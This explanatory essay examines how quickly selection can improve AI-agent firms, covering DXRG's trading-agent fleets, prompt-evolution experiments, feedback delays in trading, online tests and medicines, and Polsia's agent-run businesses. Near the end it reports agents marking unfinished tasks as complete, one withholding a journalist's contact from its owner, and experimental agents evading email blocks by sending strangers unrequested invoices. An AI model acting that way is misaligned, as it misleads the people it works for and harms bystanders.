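Here rᵢ is agent i's return, μ is the average return, F is a signal that both agents trade on, and εᵢ is luck that affects only agent i. A larger β makes the agents more alike. In calm conditions both lose money in 39% of periods, and under stress, with a larger β, both do so in 79%. Most of that increase comes from the simulation's assumption that each agent loses more often under stress, in 85% of periods instead of 60%. Two independent agents would both lose in 36% of periods in calm conditions and 72% under stress, so likeness adds only three points in calm conditions and seven under stress.

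Similarity between funds matters far more for rare disasters. If two funds each have a 1% chance of ruin in any given week, both will be ruined in the same week on average once in 10,000 weeks if they are independent, and once in 100 if they hold identical portfolios.

A firm can reduce this risk by trading in markets that are too difficult for most managers. Acadian recommends expanding into such markets, using detailed models of trading costs. A rival that obtained the strategy's code would still need those models, and enough experience with thinly traded shares to know when to trust them.

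## A fleet of 3,505 trading agents built on one model

In February 2026 the company DXRG opened DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day contest in which one AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, traded for 3,505 accounts that owners had funded with real money. Each account resembled a tiny firm with its own capital and instructions but the same staff as every other firm. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the contest in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. They work at DXRG and built the system, and many of their figures come from the company's own logs, though anyone can look up the trades on a public blockchain.

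### What the owners could change

The agents traded 12 memecoins, crypto tokens that people mostly buy as a joke or a fad. Roughly every five minutes, each agent received a prompt with market prices, its portfolio, its recent actions and its owner's settings, and had to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could write a strategy in plain language and set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how much to spend, how long to hold and how widely to spread the money. The sliders alone allow 3,125 combinations. Owners could not place trades themselves. The model, prompt template and hardware stayed the same throughout.

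The settings affected how the agents traded. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of their turns, and those on the highest traded in 16.8%. The trade-size slider changed the typical purchase from about 2% of an account's available money to about 95%.

Small changes to the template also affected how the agents behaved, as DXRG had learned from 24 revisions before launch. In one version, a sentence about the 2.3% fee on every trade was in the eighth paragraph, and agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph, agents mentioned fees in 74%. Another version gave agents at each activity level a rough guide to how often they should do nothing. The agents treated the numbers as targets, and those on the highest setting traded less than those on the middle one. A firm that copied the model but rewrote the prompt from memory could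 easily get an agent that trades differently.

### The rush into one token

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token named FEET within one hour. The agents could not message one another, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and price that the next agents saw. Human speculators get into the same feedback loop, and Barton and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the shared model and prompt. The agents also sold together. In the largest rush to sell a token, 438 sales came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

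Barton and colleagues report that 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute periods when some agents bought a token and others sold it. They see this as a sign of lasting variety, which they credit to the agents' different settings and portfolios. But a period needs only one purchase and one sale to count, so one with 400 purchases and a single sale would qualify.

A second paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the accounts' portfolios became more alike. The average overlap between pairs of accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number at least one held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of that increase probably came from the rules, because the organizers periodically removed the token with the lowest market value, which left fewer to choose from. Two accounts that each picked four tokens at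 random would have an average overlap of 0.22 with 12 tokens on offer and 0.36 with eight.

The median account ended at 49.2% of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet owners together withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Large accounts may have lost less than small ones, or owners may have withdrawn money that their agents had never spent.

Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to pick winners. Of the 87 active owners who used the sliders and strategy box but never the chat, 41% made a profit. Owners chose these habits themselves, so the careful owners may have done well for other reasons, such as taking money out sooner.

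### The successor fleet and the list of nine assets

DXRG's next fleet traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and let traders take a position larger than the money they put up.

| | DX Terminal Pro | Successor fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | From 8 June 2026, with data to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in all, 91 to 117 active at a time |
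| Model | Qwen3-235B for every agent | Qwen3.7-plus for nearly all |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated, $10,000 per account |
| Assets | 12 memecoins | About 100 futures contracts |
| Result | Median account kept 49% of its value | Combined loss of $217,000 by 26 July |

Settings again explained much of what the agents did. Each step up the risk slider added an average of 0.425 to leverage, which is the size of a position divided by the money behind it. Market conditions had almost no influence on leverage. Its median was 5.0 for both the calmest sixth of positions and the most volatile sixth, where prices moved 5.7 times as much.

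The agents' choice of assets depended heavily on a list in the prompt, which showed the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in listed assets, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the list, because an asset that has just jumped attracts traders even without the list.

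Barton and colleagues therefore looked at the boundary. The list included the third-biggest riser but not the fourth, though the two differed little otherwise. Agents opened 290 positions in assets ranked third and 160 in assets ranked fourth. Interest also falls gradually with rank, so the researchers used regression discontinuity, a method that separates a sudden break from a gradual trend. They estimated a 1.75-fold jump at the boundary, with a plausible range of 1.49 to 2.06. The trend on the displayed side is hard to estimate from only three ranks, but a gap this large very likely comes from the display. Among assets that had just moved sharply, the agents' picks did slightly worse over the next hour than random ones.

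Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. Over four days in August, the successor fleet made money on 41% of its completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Even without fees, it would have lost $148,000 by late July. Losses on the real exchange would probably have been larger, since the simulated one filled every order at the current price and closed failing positions about twice as late. A better model might not have helped, because when the company replayed 416 recorded situations with three models, including Claude Fable 5, the quality of their decisions did not differ measurably.

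### What selection could remove

Selection among these accounts could not have improved the model or the list, because nearly all the accounts shared them. Only DXRG could redesign the list. The heritable differences were in the configuration, which consisted of a few slider positions and a page of text. An operator could copy it perfectly in a second.

Some of those differences came with a much higher risk of liquidation, in which an exchange forcibly closes a position because losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. Liquidations made up 205 of the fleet's 6,400 closed positions and 74% of its gross losses. Of the 205, 128 (62%) belonged to agents that followed a momentum strategy, betting that recent price moves would continue, and had the trading-frequency slider at 5. These agents held about 11% of the positions, so their liquidation rate was about 18%, against 1.4% for everyone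 else. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

If an operator had closed every account at its first liquidation, with 11% of accounts starting with the bad combination and every account opening one position per round, the share with that combination would have fallen to 9.3% after one round, 4.6% after five and 1.9% after ten. Filling the vacancies with copies of randomly chosen survivors would leave these percentages unchanged. The 70 agents in the group opened about ten positions each in six and a half weeks, so selection could have removed most of the bad settings in that time. By comparison, the depots with evening loading would need almost four years to gain nine percentage points.

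The calculation probably overstates what selection would achieve. The researchers found the group by searching the data for where liquidations clustered, and the worst group in one period usually does less badly in the next. In the real fleet, a liquidation cost only the money behind that position, and the agent kept trading.

Finding good settings would have been much harder. Barton and colleagues sorted the agents by strategy, prompt template and starting date, and no group made money reliably. An agent's rank in one period was almost unrelated to its rank in the next (correlation 0.018), so an operator who copied the best accounts would mostly have copied lucky ones. In one comparison, two otherwise identical setups that ran 15 minutes apart ended $88 down and $21 up.

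### An experiment in which agents reproduce

Owners chose the settings in both fleets, and nobody replaced failed accounts with copies of successful ones. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added that step on a small scale in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

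Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each word or word fragment it wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a descendant of one of the five most profitable, which they created by having the model rewrite the parent's prompt with some variation. A third population had no payments, and two randomly chosen agents left each round. The researchers ran each version ten times.

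| Market | Correct answers, first to last round | Words and fragments per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded mistakes. The model makes fewer errors when it writes out its reasoning, and the market made that expensive. Surviving prompts included the instruction to be "a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

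Without selection, the control population in the third row still moved on average towards longer and more accurate answers, though the change could be due to chance. In the Price equation, this drift belongs to the transmission term. Some of the rise to 94% may also come from the rewriting, but accuracy in that market ended significantly higher than in the population without selection. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rules, so the improvement happened in the population, not in individual agents. Arithmetic suits selection unusually well because every round immediately shows which agents were right, whereas luck had a much larger effect on the trading fleet's results.

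### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

When agents share a model, they may also make the same mistakes at the same time. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a review of security in trading agents, repeat an estimate that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market are worth about 1.4 independent ones. It comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, who used this formula:

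independent forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Begin and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.70, which gives 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, for 10 agents. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding agents barely helps, and a thousand would also be worth about 1.4.

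The estimate comes from agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They answered two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a quiz about popular misconceptions, and did not forecast future events, as the phrase "ten forecasters" might suggest. A quiz designed around common errors probably raises the correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, ten agents betting against one another got 67.6% right, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent. Across four small models from different developers, the correlation was lower, at 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

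Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, a late stage in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, that stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to trading. They asked seven models what they would do in 64 market situations, then removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly for more capable ones, so averaging many models could remove only about half the variance of a single model's remainder.

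In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the AI agents' similarity did no harm while the information they shared was correct. Prices followed true value more closely as the agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The result reversed when every agent read the same eight comments, which falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error in a market of only AI agents was then five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

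### Does keeping the agents apart help?

The DXRG agents converged without talking to one another, and so did some agents in a newer test with live prices and simulated money. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents from four model families for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents were in groups of ten, some isolated and others with message boards or shared notes. All 50 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten in isolation. Five of those ten bought in the same second.

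Communication made the agents in some groups more alike. Isolated DeepSeek agents had an average of 14% of their money in common holdings, excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, compared with 30% to 40% in the DeepSeek groups that could communicate. Agents that could communicate also sold the same shares at nearly the same time more often. The test had only one group for each combination of model and arrangement, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

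Even when trading agents run on different models, one model can place most of the orders, because the models may not all trade on the same news. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they added explanations to a plain announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. The same paper cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less than human professionals had, so agents that share a model need not herd more than people do.

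Varying when agents make decisions may prevent crashes more effectively than varying which model they use. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which 400 agents read one fake headline. When every agent made a decision every four minutes, the market crashed in every run, even when the agents used three different models. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs. With 600 agents on their own intervals, it crashed in 97%.

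## How soon markets show which firm is better in trading, online services and medicines

An operator could copy any of DXRG's trading agents in a second, but weeks of trading did not show which ones were worth copying. Feedback latency, the time between a decision and evidence good enough to judge it, can therefore slow selection even when copying is almost free. The delay varies by business. An online shop can often judge a change within two weeks, a drug company needs years, and an investor may have to wait decades.

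### How many rounds, and how long each one lasts

Suppose a better kind of firm starts with 1% of a market and grows f times as much as its rivals in each round. To reach 99%, the ratio of its share to theirs has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801. That takes

rounds = ln 9,801 / ln f

time = rounds × (copying time + feedback latency)

| Growth per round, compared with rivals | Rounds from 1% to 99% | Time with two-week rounds | Time with four-year rounds |
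|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 96 | 3.7 years | 386 years |
| 2 times | 13 | 6 months | 53 years |
| 100 times | 2 | 4 weeks | 8 years |

The cost of copying mostly affects f. A firm that can afford to grow only 10% faster than its rivals each round needs 96 rounds, while one that can make a hundred copies of itself each round needs two. Cheap copying therefore makes selection about 48 times faster, whatever the length of a round. Even cheaper copying could save only one more round.

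Faster copying helps much less if feedback is slow. Suppose a company with human staff needs a year to hire and train a copy of its best branch. If it can judge a branch in two weeks, instant copying shortens a round of judging and copying from 54 weeks to two. If judging takes four years, instant copying only shortens the round from five years to four. Increasing the number of branches a hundredfold also takes customers and money, which the owner can't copy.

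Strong copying also makes it more harmful to pick the wrong firm. Suppose 100 firms differ in skill with a standard deviation of 1, and luck adds a standard deviation of 3 to one round's results. The best result will be about 7.9 above average, but luck causes nine tenths of the variance, so the winner's skill will average only 0.8 above the mean. If the round lasts nine times as long, luck partly cancels out and the winner's skill averages 1.8 above the mean. The most skilled of the 100 firms would typically have a skill 2.5 above the mean.

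Slow growth over many rounds averages out much of the luck, because a firm that grows 10% after a lucky round loses ground again when its luck turns. A firm that starts with 1% of the market and makes a hundred copies of itself after a lucky round already has about half the market by the time its luck turns. Even slow growth doesn't guarantee that the better firm wins, because selection can eventually favor less skilled firms, as in the model in *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017).

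### Trading: why a good record takes 15 years

A trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 might return 5% a year more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 10%. Over t years the expected gain grows in proportion to t. The effect of luck grows only in proportion to √t, because good and bad years partly cancel. For a strategy with Sharpe ratio S, the expected gain measured in standard deviations of luck is

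significance = S × √t

Statisticians usually require a result at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which luck alone produces, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (1.96 / 0.5)², or about 15 years, to have a 50% chance of passing this test, and 31 years to have an 80% chance. It also takes about 31 years to have a 50% chance of distinguishing that strategy from an equally volatile one with a ratio of 1, if their results are unrelated.

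Farmer's *Market force, ecology and evolution* (2000) uses this formula to explain why investors like to see a five-year record. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which traders consider good, needs a record of about four years. The calculation assumes that returns follow a bell curve, and many don't. According to Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, a strategy prone to rare, large losses needs a longer record.

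Farmer adds the time a successful fund needs to build up capital. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests everything takes about ten years to grow tenfold, so it needs about 30 years to turn $1 million into $1 billion. If outside investors help it double every year, it needs about ten. The firm can copy its code at once, but the strategy's share of the market depends on how much capital the firm has.

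Some trading firms get feedback much sooner because they make many independent bets. A market maker that places thousands of small, mostly unrelated trades a day may have a Sharpe ratio of 10, in which case two weeks of results are enough to show that its profit is not luck. A fund that makes ten big bets a year has little of this advantage.

### What 91 runs of trading agents could show

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much a year of trading shows about AI agents. The test, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rise from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, an agent reads prices and news for 56 large companies and decides what to buy or sell. Six models from four developers completed 91 runs.

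Wang split each run's return into two parts. One came from holding shares in general, or a style of share such as growth companies. The rest, called alpha, is what an agent gains by picking the right shares. Luck could explain every run's alpha. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with a plausible range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents' choices probably added nothing.

A single run could show little about an agent's skill, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to stand out from chance, and one with a real alpha of 2% a year would need about 52 years to do so. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. An owner who ran each model once and copied the winner would often have copied the wrong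 one.

The models ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 3B to the mid-size Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't settle whether the strongest models can pick shares. They do show that an agent's owner can see how a setting changes its behaviour long before learning whether the setting makes money. Adding a rule to keep 30% in cash when markets look uncertain cut the proportion of money that GPT-5.6 Luna held in shares by about 30 percentage points, and it did so in all six comparisons.

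### How slowly investors who are wrong lose their money

Markets also select among investors by moving money from those who are wrong to those who are right. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) modelled an economy in which some investors misjudge the growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, those who misjudge growth eventually lose out, but Yan found this process "excessively slow" with realistic numbers.

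A simple case shows why. Suppose two investors value each doubling of their wealth equally, and one of them overestimates the yearly return on shares. Let u be the size of the mistake divided by the volatility of shares. After t years, the mistaken investor's wealth, as a fraction of what it would have been relative to the other's, is typically

e^(−u² × t / 2)

If the mistake is two percentage points and the volatility is 20%, u is 0.1 and the fraction takes 139 years to fall to a half. The term u² × t is the square of the significance formula above, with u in place of the Sharpe ratio, so money moves slowly for the same reason that evidence accumulates slowly.

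However, mistakes about many assets add up. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) found that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years. In the simple formula, 24 unrelated mistakes of the size above would cost him about as much.

Selection can also favour an irrational investor, and Yan found that slight differences in preferences are enough for one to dominate the market. In the example above, the mistaken investor would lose no ground if he spent half a percentage point less of his wealth each year than the other. Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, found that under some common assumptions about attitudes to risk and saving, investors with wrong beliefs can survive permanently even if everyone has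 the same preferences. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which different kinds of trader can settle into a stable mixture. These are theories about investors, but a trading firm with mediocre methods and low costs might survive in much the same way.

### Online services: days or weeks

An online shop can test a change by showing it to a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two halves buy. Because chance decides who sees which version, the shop doesn't have to wait for luck to even out over the years. The usual rule of thumb for the number of visitors is

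visitors per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of visitors who buy something, and d is the smallest change in that share that the shop wants to detect. If 5% of visitors buy and the shop wants to detect a rise to 5.25%, it needs 121,600 visitors per version. With 20,000 visitors a day, that takes 12 days. With 2,000 a day it takes four months, so a new firm with few customers learns much more slowly than a large one. Smaller gains also take longer to detect, and the larger shop would need ten months for a rise from 5% to 5.05%.

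Ron Kohavi, who led work on online experiments at Microsoft, advises running a test for at least a week, because weekend visitors behave differently. In 2022 Kohavi and two colleagues collected figures on how often tests find a gain. The rate was about a third across Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, about 10% at Booking.com and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. Tests therefore found no gain from most of the ideas that experienced staff had thought worth building.

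Some of the changes that win a shop's online tests are also flukes. Suppose 8 of 100 ideas are real improvements and the other 92 do nothing. A standard test passes 80% of the real ones, or 6.4, and 2.5% of the useless ones, or 2.3. About a quarter of the changes the shop then rolls out to all its visitors are therefore flukes. Copying the best trading account of the month would pick flukes far more often.

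Online services are often held back by how long ideas wait to be built and tested, rather than by slow feedback. In 2012 an idea for a longer advertising headline at Bing sat on a list for more than six months because nobody thought it important. An engineer then built it in a few days, and within hours revenue rose so much that it set off an alarm meant to catch errors. The change was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Agents that could build and test every idea on the list would have discovered its value months earlier, so cheaper staff may speed up selection among online services more than anything else.

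But these tests compare two versions of a page, not two firms. Nobody assigns customers to rival companies at random, and a subscription business may need a year to learn how many customers renew.

### Medicines: years, even for a drug found with AI

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, and had a candidate after about 18 months, in early 2021. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

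The whole round would then last about ten or eleven years. Even if AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, that would have saved only another 18 months. Copying the drug is easy, since a chemical plant can make millions of identical pills and any competent rival could do the same if there were no patents.

Much of the wait comes from the disease. Patients lose lung capacity slowly and unevenly, so Phase 3 trials of such drugs usually treat each patient for about a year, after months of recruitment. The earlier trial of rentosertib lasted 12 weeks and had 71 patients in four groups. Those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but the plausible average gain for the high-dose group ranged from 11 to 186 millilitres.

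Early results in this disease have misled companies before. FibroGen's pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity by about 60% in a trial of 103 patients, but showed no significant benefit in a trial of 356 in 2023. Harvey and Liu (2015) mention in *Backtesting*, an article on trading strategies, that medical researchers call this pattern the winner's curse. A small study is most likely to report a discovery when luck has exaggerated the effect.

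### Gwern on slow and fast feedback

Firms can't wait ten years to learn whether each decision was right, so they rely on quicker signals. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which argues that firms don't replicate, describes how two kinds of feedback work together. Outer feedback, such as bankruptcy, is slow but hard to cheat, while inner feedback, such as the number of daily users, is fast but may be misleading.

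A firm would learn almost nothing from bankruptcy alone, because bankruptcy is a single outcome of millions or billions of decisions, and nobody can tell whether the accountant, the location or a war was to blame. The only general remedy is to compare many companies and see which choices are more common among the survivors, a method Gwern calls "horrifically expensive & slow".

The essay's best example of combining a fast signal with a slow one is a system that learned to play a team video game called capture the flag. During a match, each of 30 agents learned from points for events such as picking up a flag. Points come often, but an agent can collect many of them and still lose. So after each set of matches, the researchers' program replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, judging strength by wins. It also changed how much each agent valued different events. The agents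 learned mostly from the points, and the match results corrected that learning.

A firm with AI staff can speed up its inner feedback far more than its outer feedback. Its agents might revise their sales methods a hundred times between annual accounts, while human staff would manage two or three revisions. If the inner measure is slightly wrong, the firm with AI staff will have gone much further in the wrong direction by the time the error shows up in the accounts. The outer feedback Gwern describes is also reliable only over many firms or many years, because a sound fund can go bankrupt in a bad week, as nearly happened in August 2007.

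### Parallel trials

Testing many variants at once saves time, but the best of them may simply be the luckiest. Harvey and Liu calculate that if ten worthless strategies each have a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. They also cite work by López de Prado and colleagues, who found that seven attempts are enough to produce a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1 on two years of past data.

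A tester can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, the winner must reach 3.5 standard deviations instead of 1.96, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 12 years instead of four. Testing all 100 in parallel is still much faster than testing them one after another, which would take almost 400 years. The correction works only if the tester counts every attempt, and Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, warn that researchers tend to report only their successes. An honest count matters more when agents try thousands of variants overnight, though logs also make counting easier.

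Parallel trials shorten the wait only if each one brings new evidence. An online shop gets new evidence from every visitor. A thousand copies of one trading agent face the same day's prices and tend to make the same mistakes, so they add little evidence. A drug company can detect a smaller benefit by enrolling twice as many patients, but each patient still has to take the drug for a year.

### Early indicators

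A firm can also act on something it can measure sooner. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales, comparing each with a random share from the same sector on the same day. Hundreds of decisions per run give more information about an agent than one yearly return. Even a weak indicator can be useful if it is available quickly. If its correlation with eventual profit is 0.3, choosing by it gives about 30% of the improvement per round that choosing by profit would, but a firm can run 48 monthly rounds in four years.

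That correlation may not last, because selection favours anything that raises the indicator, whether or not it raises profit. Kohavi has described a bug at Bing that made search results worse. Queries per person rose more than 10% and revenue per person more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. A firm that selected for those numbers would have kept the bug. Bing's team preferred to measure how often people came back.

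In medicine, an indicator can predict an outcome well and still be useless as a target, and treating it as one can kill patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a sign of danger. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

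### Simulated customers

Firms can replace the slow part of the test with a model of the customer or the market. Gwern gives the example of PILCO, a machine-learning program that builds a model of its surroundings and plans inside it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole in as few as ten attempts, while methods without such a model may struggle after 10,000. But it needs too much computing to handle problems much harder than the pole.

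Language models can now simulate customers. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how Americans had responded in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects but tended to be too large. Survey answers are easier to predict than spending, but a shop could use such a model to decide which ideas to test on real customers.

Suppose the simulation keeps three quarters of the good ideas and a quarter of the bad ones. Of the earlier 100 ideas, six good and 23 bad would go on to real tests. The share of tested ideas that work would rise from 8% to 21%, and flukes would fall from about a quarter of the winners to about a tenth. Each real test would take as long as before, but the shop would run 29 instead of 100.

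Testing a trading rule on past prices is also a simulation, and Wang found that such tests can easily mislead. A simple rule that traded on earnings headlines seemed to make 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date, which let the rule trade on evening news at that afternoon's price. It lost 0.07% per trade when it could use each headline only after its publication and traded at the next opening. A model's memory can also distort the results. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall much of how individual shares had moved in 2022, so a good result on old prices may not carry over to new ones.

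Simulated customers may have similar flaws. If the same model plays both the sales agent and the customer, the customer may prefer a sales pitch because it is what the model would have written. Selection over thousands of simulated rounds would also favor tactics that exploit the model's errors about people. Regular tests with real buyers would expose such errors, but only as fast as real buyers decide.

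## Polsia's thousands of small companies run by one set of AI agents

Buyers still take time to decide, but a person can now start a business in an afternoon. On Polsia, a website that opened in December 2025, a customer describes an idea, or presses a "Surprise Me" button to get one, and within hours has a live site, branding and some initial marketing. AI agents then run the business for about $50 a month plus 20% of its revenue. Polsia's founder, Ben Cera, who also goes by Ben Broca, has no employees.

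*How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, by the newsletter writer henrythe9th, describes how Polsia works. Each new company gets a web server, a database, an email address, and accounts for taking payments and buying adverts on Facebook. Every night the agents, which all run on Anthropic's Claude, review each company's state, choose the most useful next task, do it and email the owner a report. When a bug comes in, one agent triages it, a second writes the fix, a third tests the fix and a fourth publishes it.

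Cera once managed 400 people at CloudKitchens, a company that runs delivery kitchens. He told Indie Hackers, in *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, that hiring, managing and coordinating people had always been the hardest part of growing a business. Polsia removes most of that work, though Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The one-person unicorn* that Cera pays outsiders, including a law firm and an infrastructure company.

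### Who counted the companies

Most of the published figures come from Cera, his software or his investors. The run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date in 2026 | Companies | Run rate | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Over 1,000 | $1 million | Cera |
| March | 3,000 | $3 million | An investor |
| Early May | 5,943 "active" | $6.3 million | Polsia's own AI agent |
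| 22 May | Over 7,600 | Approaching $10 million | Cera's funding announcement |
| July | 10,000 paying customers | $10 million expected for the year | Wall Street Journal |

AI Native Playbook's *Polsia* gives the February date. The March figures come from *Polsia*, a statement by Conrad, a partner at True Ventures, which had invested in the company. The May figures come from Cera's email agent, which answered in his place after henrythe9th asked him for an interview and he passed on the request. Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026) covers the funding announcement, and The Currency's *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee* carries the Journal's article.

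The early figures don't quite agree. Conrad writes that Polsia passed $1 million within a month of its launch, but Cera said in Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* that it was making almost $800,000 a year nearly two months after launching. The $6.3 million figure is harder to interpret. In one place henrythe9th treats it as Polsia's own revenue, and in another as the money flowing through its customers' companies. If it is Polsia's revenue, subscriptions from 5,943 companies would account for only about $3.6 million. Cera has confirmed that the run rate includes one-off purchases such as domain names.

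Outsiders have confirmed less. *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn* (Schneider, 2026) reports that investors put in $30 million at a valuation of $250 million. The investors presumably looked at the accounts first. The best later figure is the Journal's report that Cera has "added" 10,000 paying customers, which could include people who have since left.

In *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, Cera told Warner that roughly 50% of customers cancel in the first month, and that many people sign up just to look around. Polsia's agent reported that 85% of customers stay in "month two". Both figures could be right if the second covers only customers who stayed past the first month. In that case, if 15% of the remaining customers left every month, 84 of 1,000 new companies would still be on the platform after a year. By comparison, about half of new American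 firms with employees are still open after five years.

### How many of them earn anything

Polsia has not published the share of its companies that have any revenue. When Warner suggested that few of them were making big money, Cera did not dispute it. He replied that fewer than 10% of shops on Shopify are profitable, and that three of the companies he built himself in 2025 made nothing. He asked for more time, which is reasonable for a platform a few months old.

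If the $6.3 million is the revenue of the 5,943 companies, the average company takes in roughly $88 a month. Polsia keeps $18 of that and charges $50 for the subscription, which leaves the owner about $20 before paying for adverts. The typical company probably earns much less, because a few successful ones usually account for most of the revenue. Some customers also use Polsia to run businesses they already had.

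Shen Daojing, a factory safety trainer in China, paid about a quarter of his salary for Polsia to build and market a fortune-telling app. Schneider describes the results as modest. The agents made a website, ran adverts and wrote to Viola Zhou, a journalist at the news site Rest of World. According to PulseAugur's *Chinese founder's 'AI company' is a one-man show using AI agents*, a summary of Zhou's article, the agent then failed to arrange the interview and never told Shen that a journalist had been in touch.

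SavvyMonk's *Solo Founder Ben Cera Raises $30M for Polsia* makes the sceptics' case. Polsia begins building as soon as a customer submits an idea, without checking whether anyone wants the product. Customers complain that agents mark tasks as complete when the result doesn't work. Critics add that owners may have abandoned many of the 7,600 companies. Polsia's rating on the review site Trustpilot was 2.1 out of 5, though from only 25 reviews, and angry customers are more likely to write one.

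An experiment that did not involve Polsia also suggests that finding customers is the hard part. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents, each on a different model, $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing. When email providers blocked the agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices for it. The agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 found the same workaround. Agents might do better in a longer trial with better instructions, since three days is very little time to build a business and most of these agents chose to sleep through much of it.

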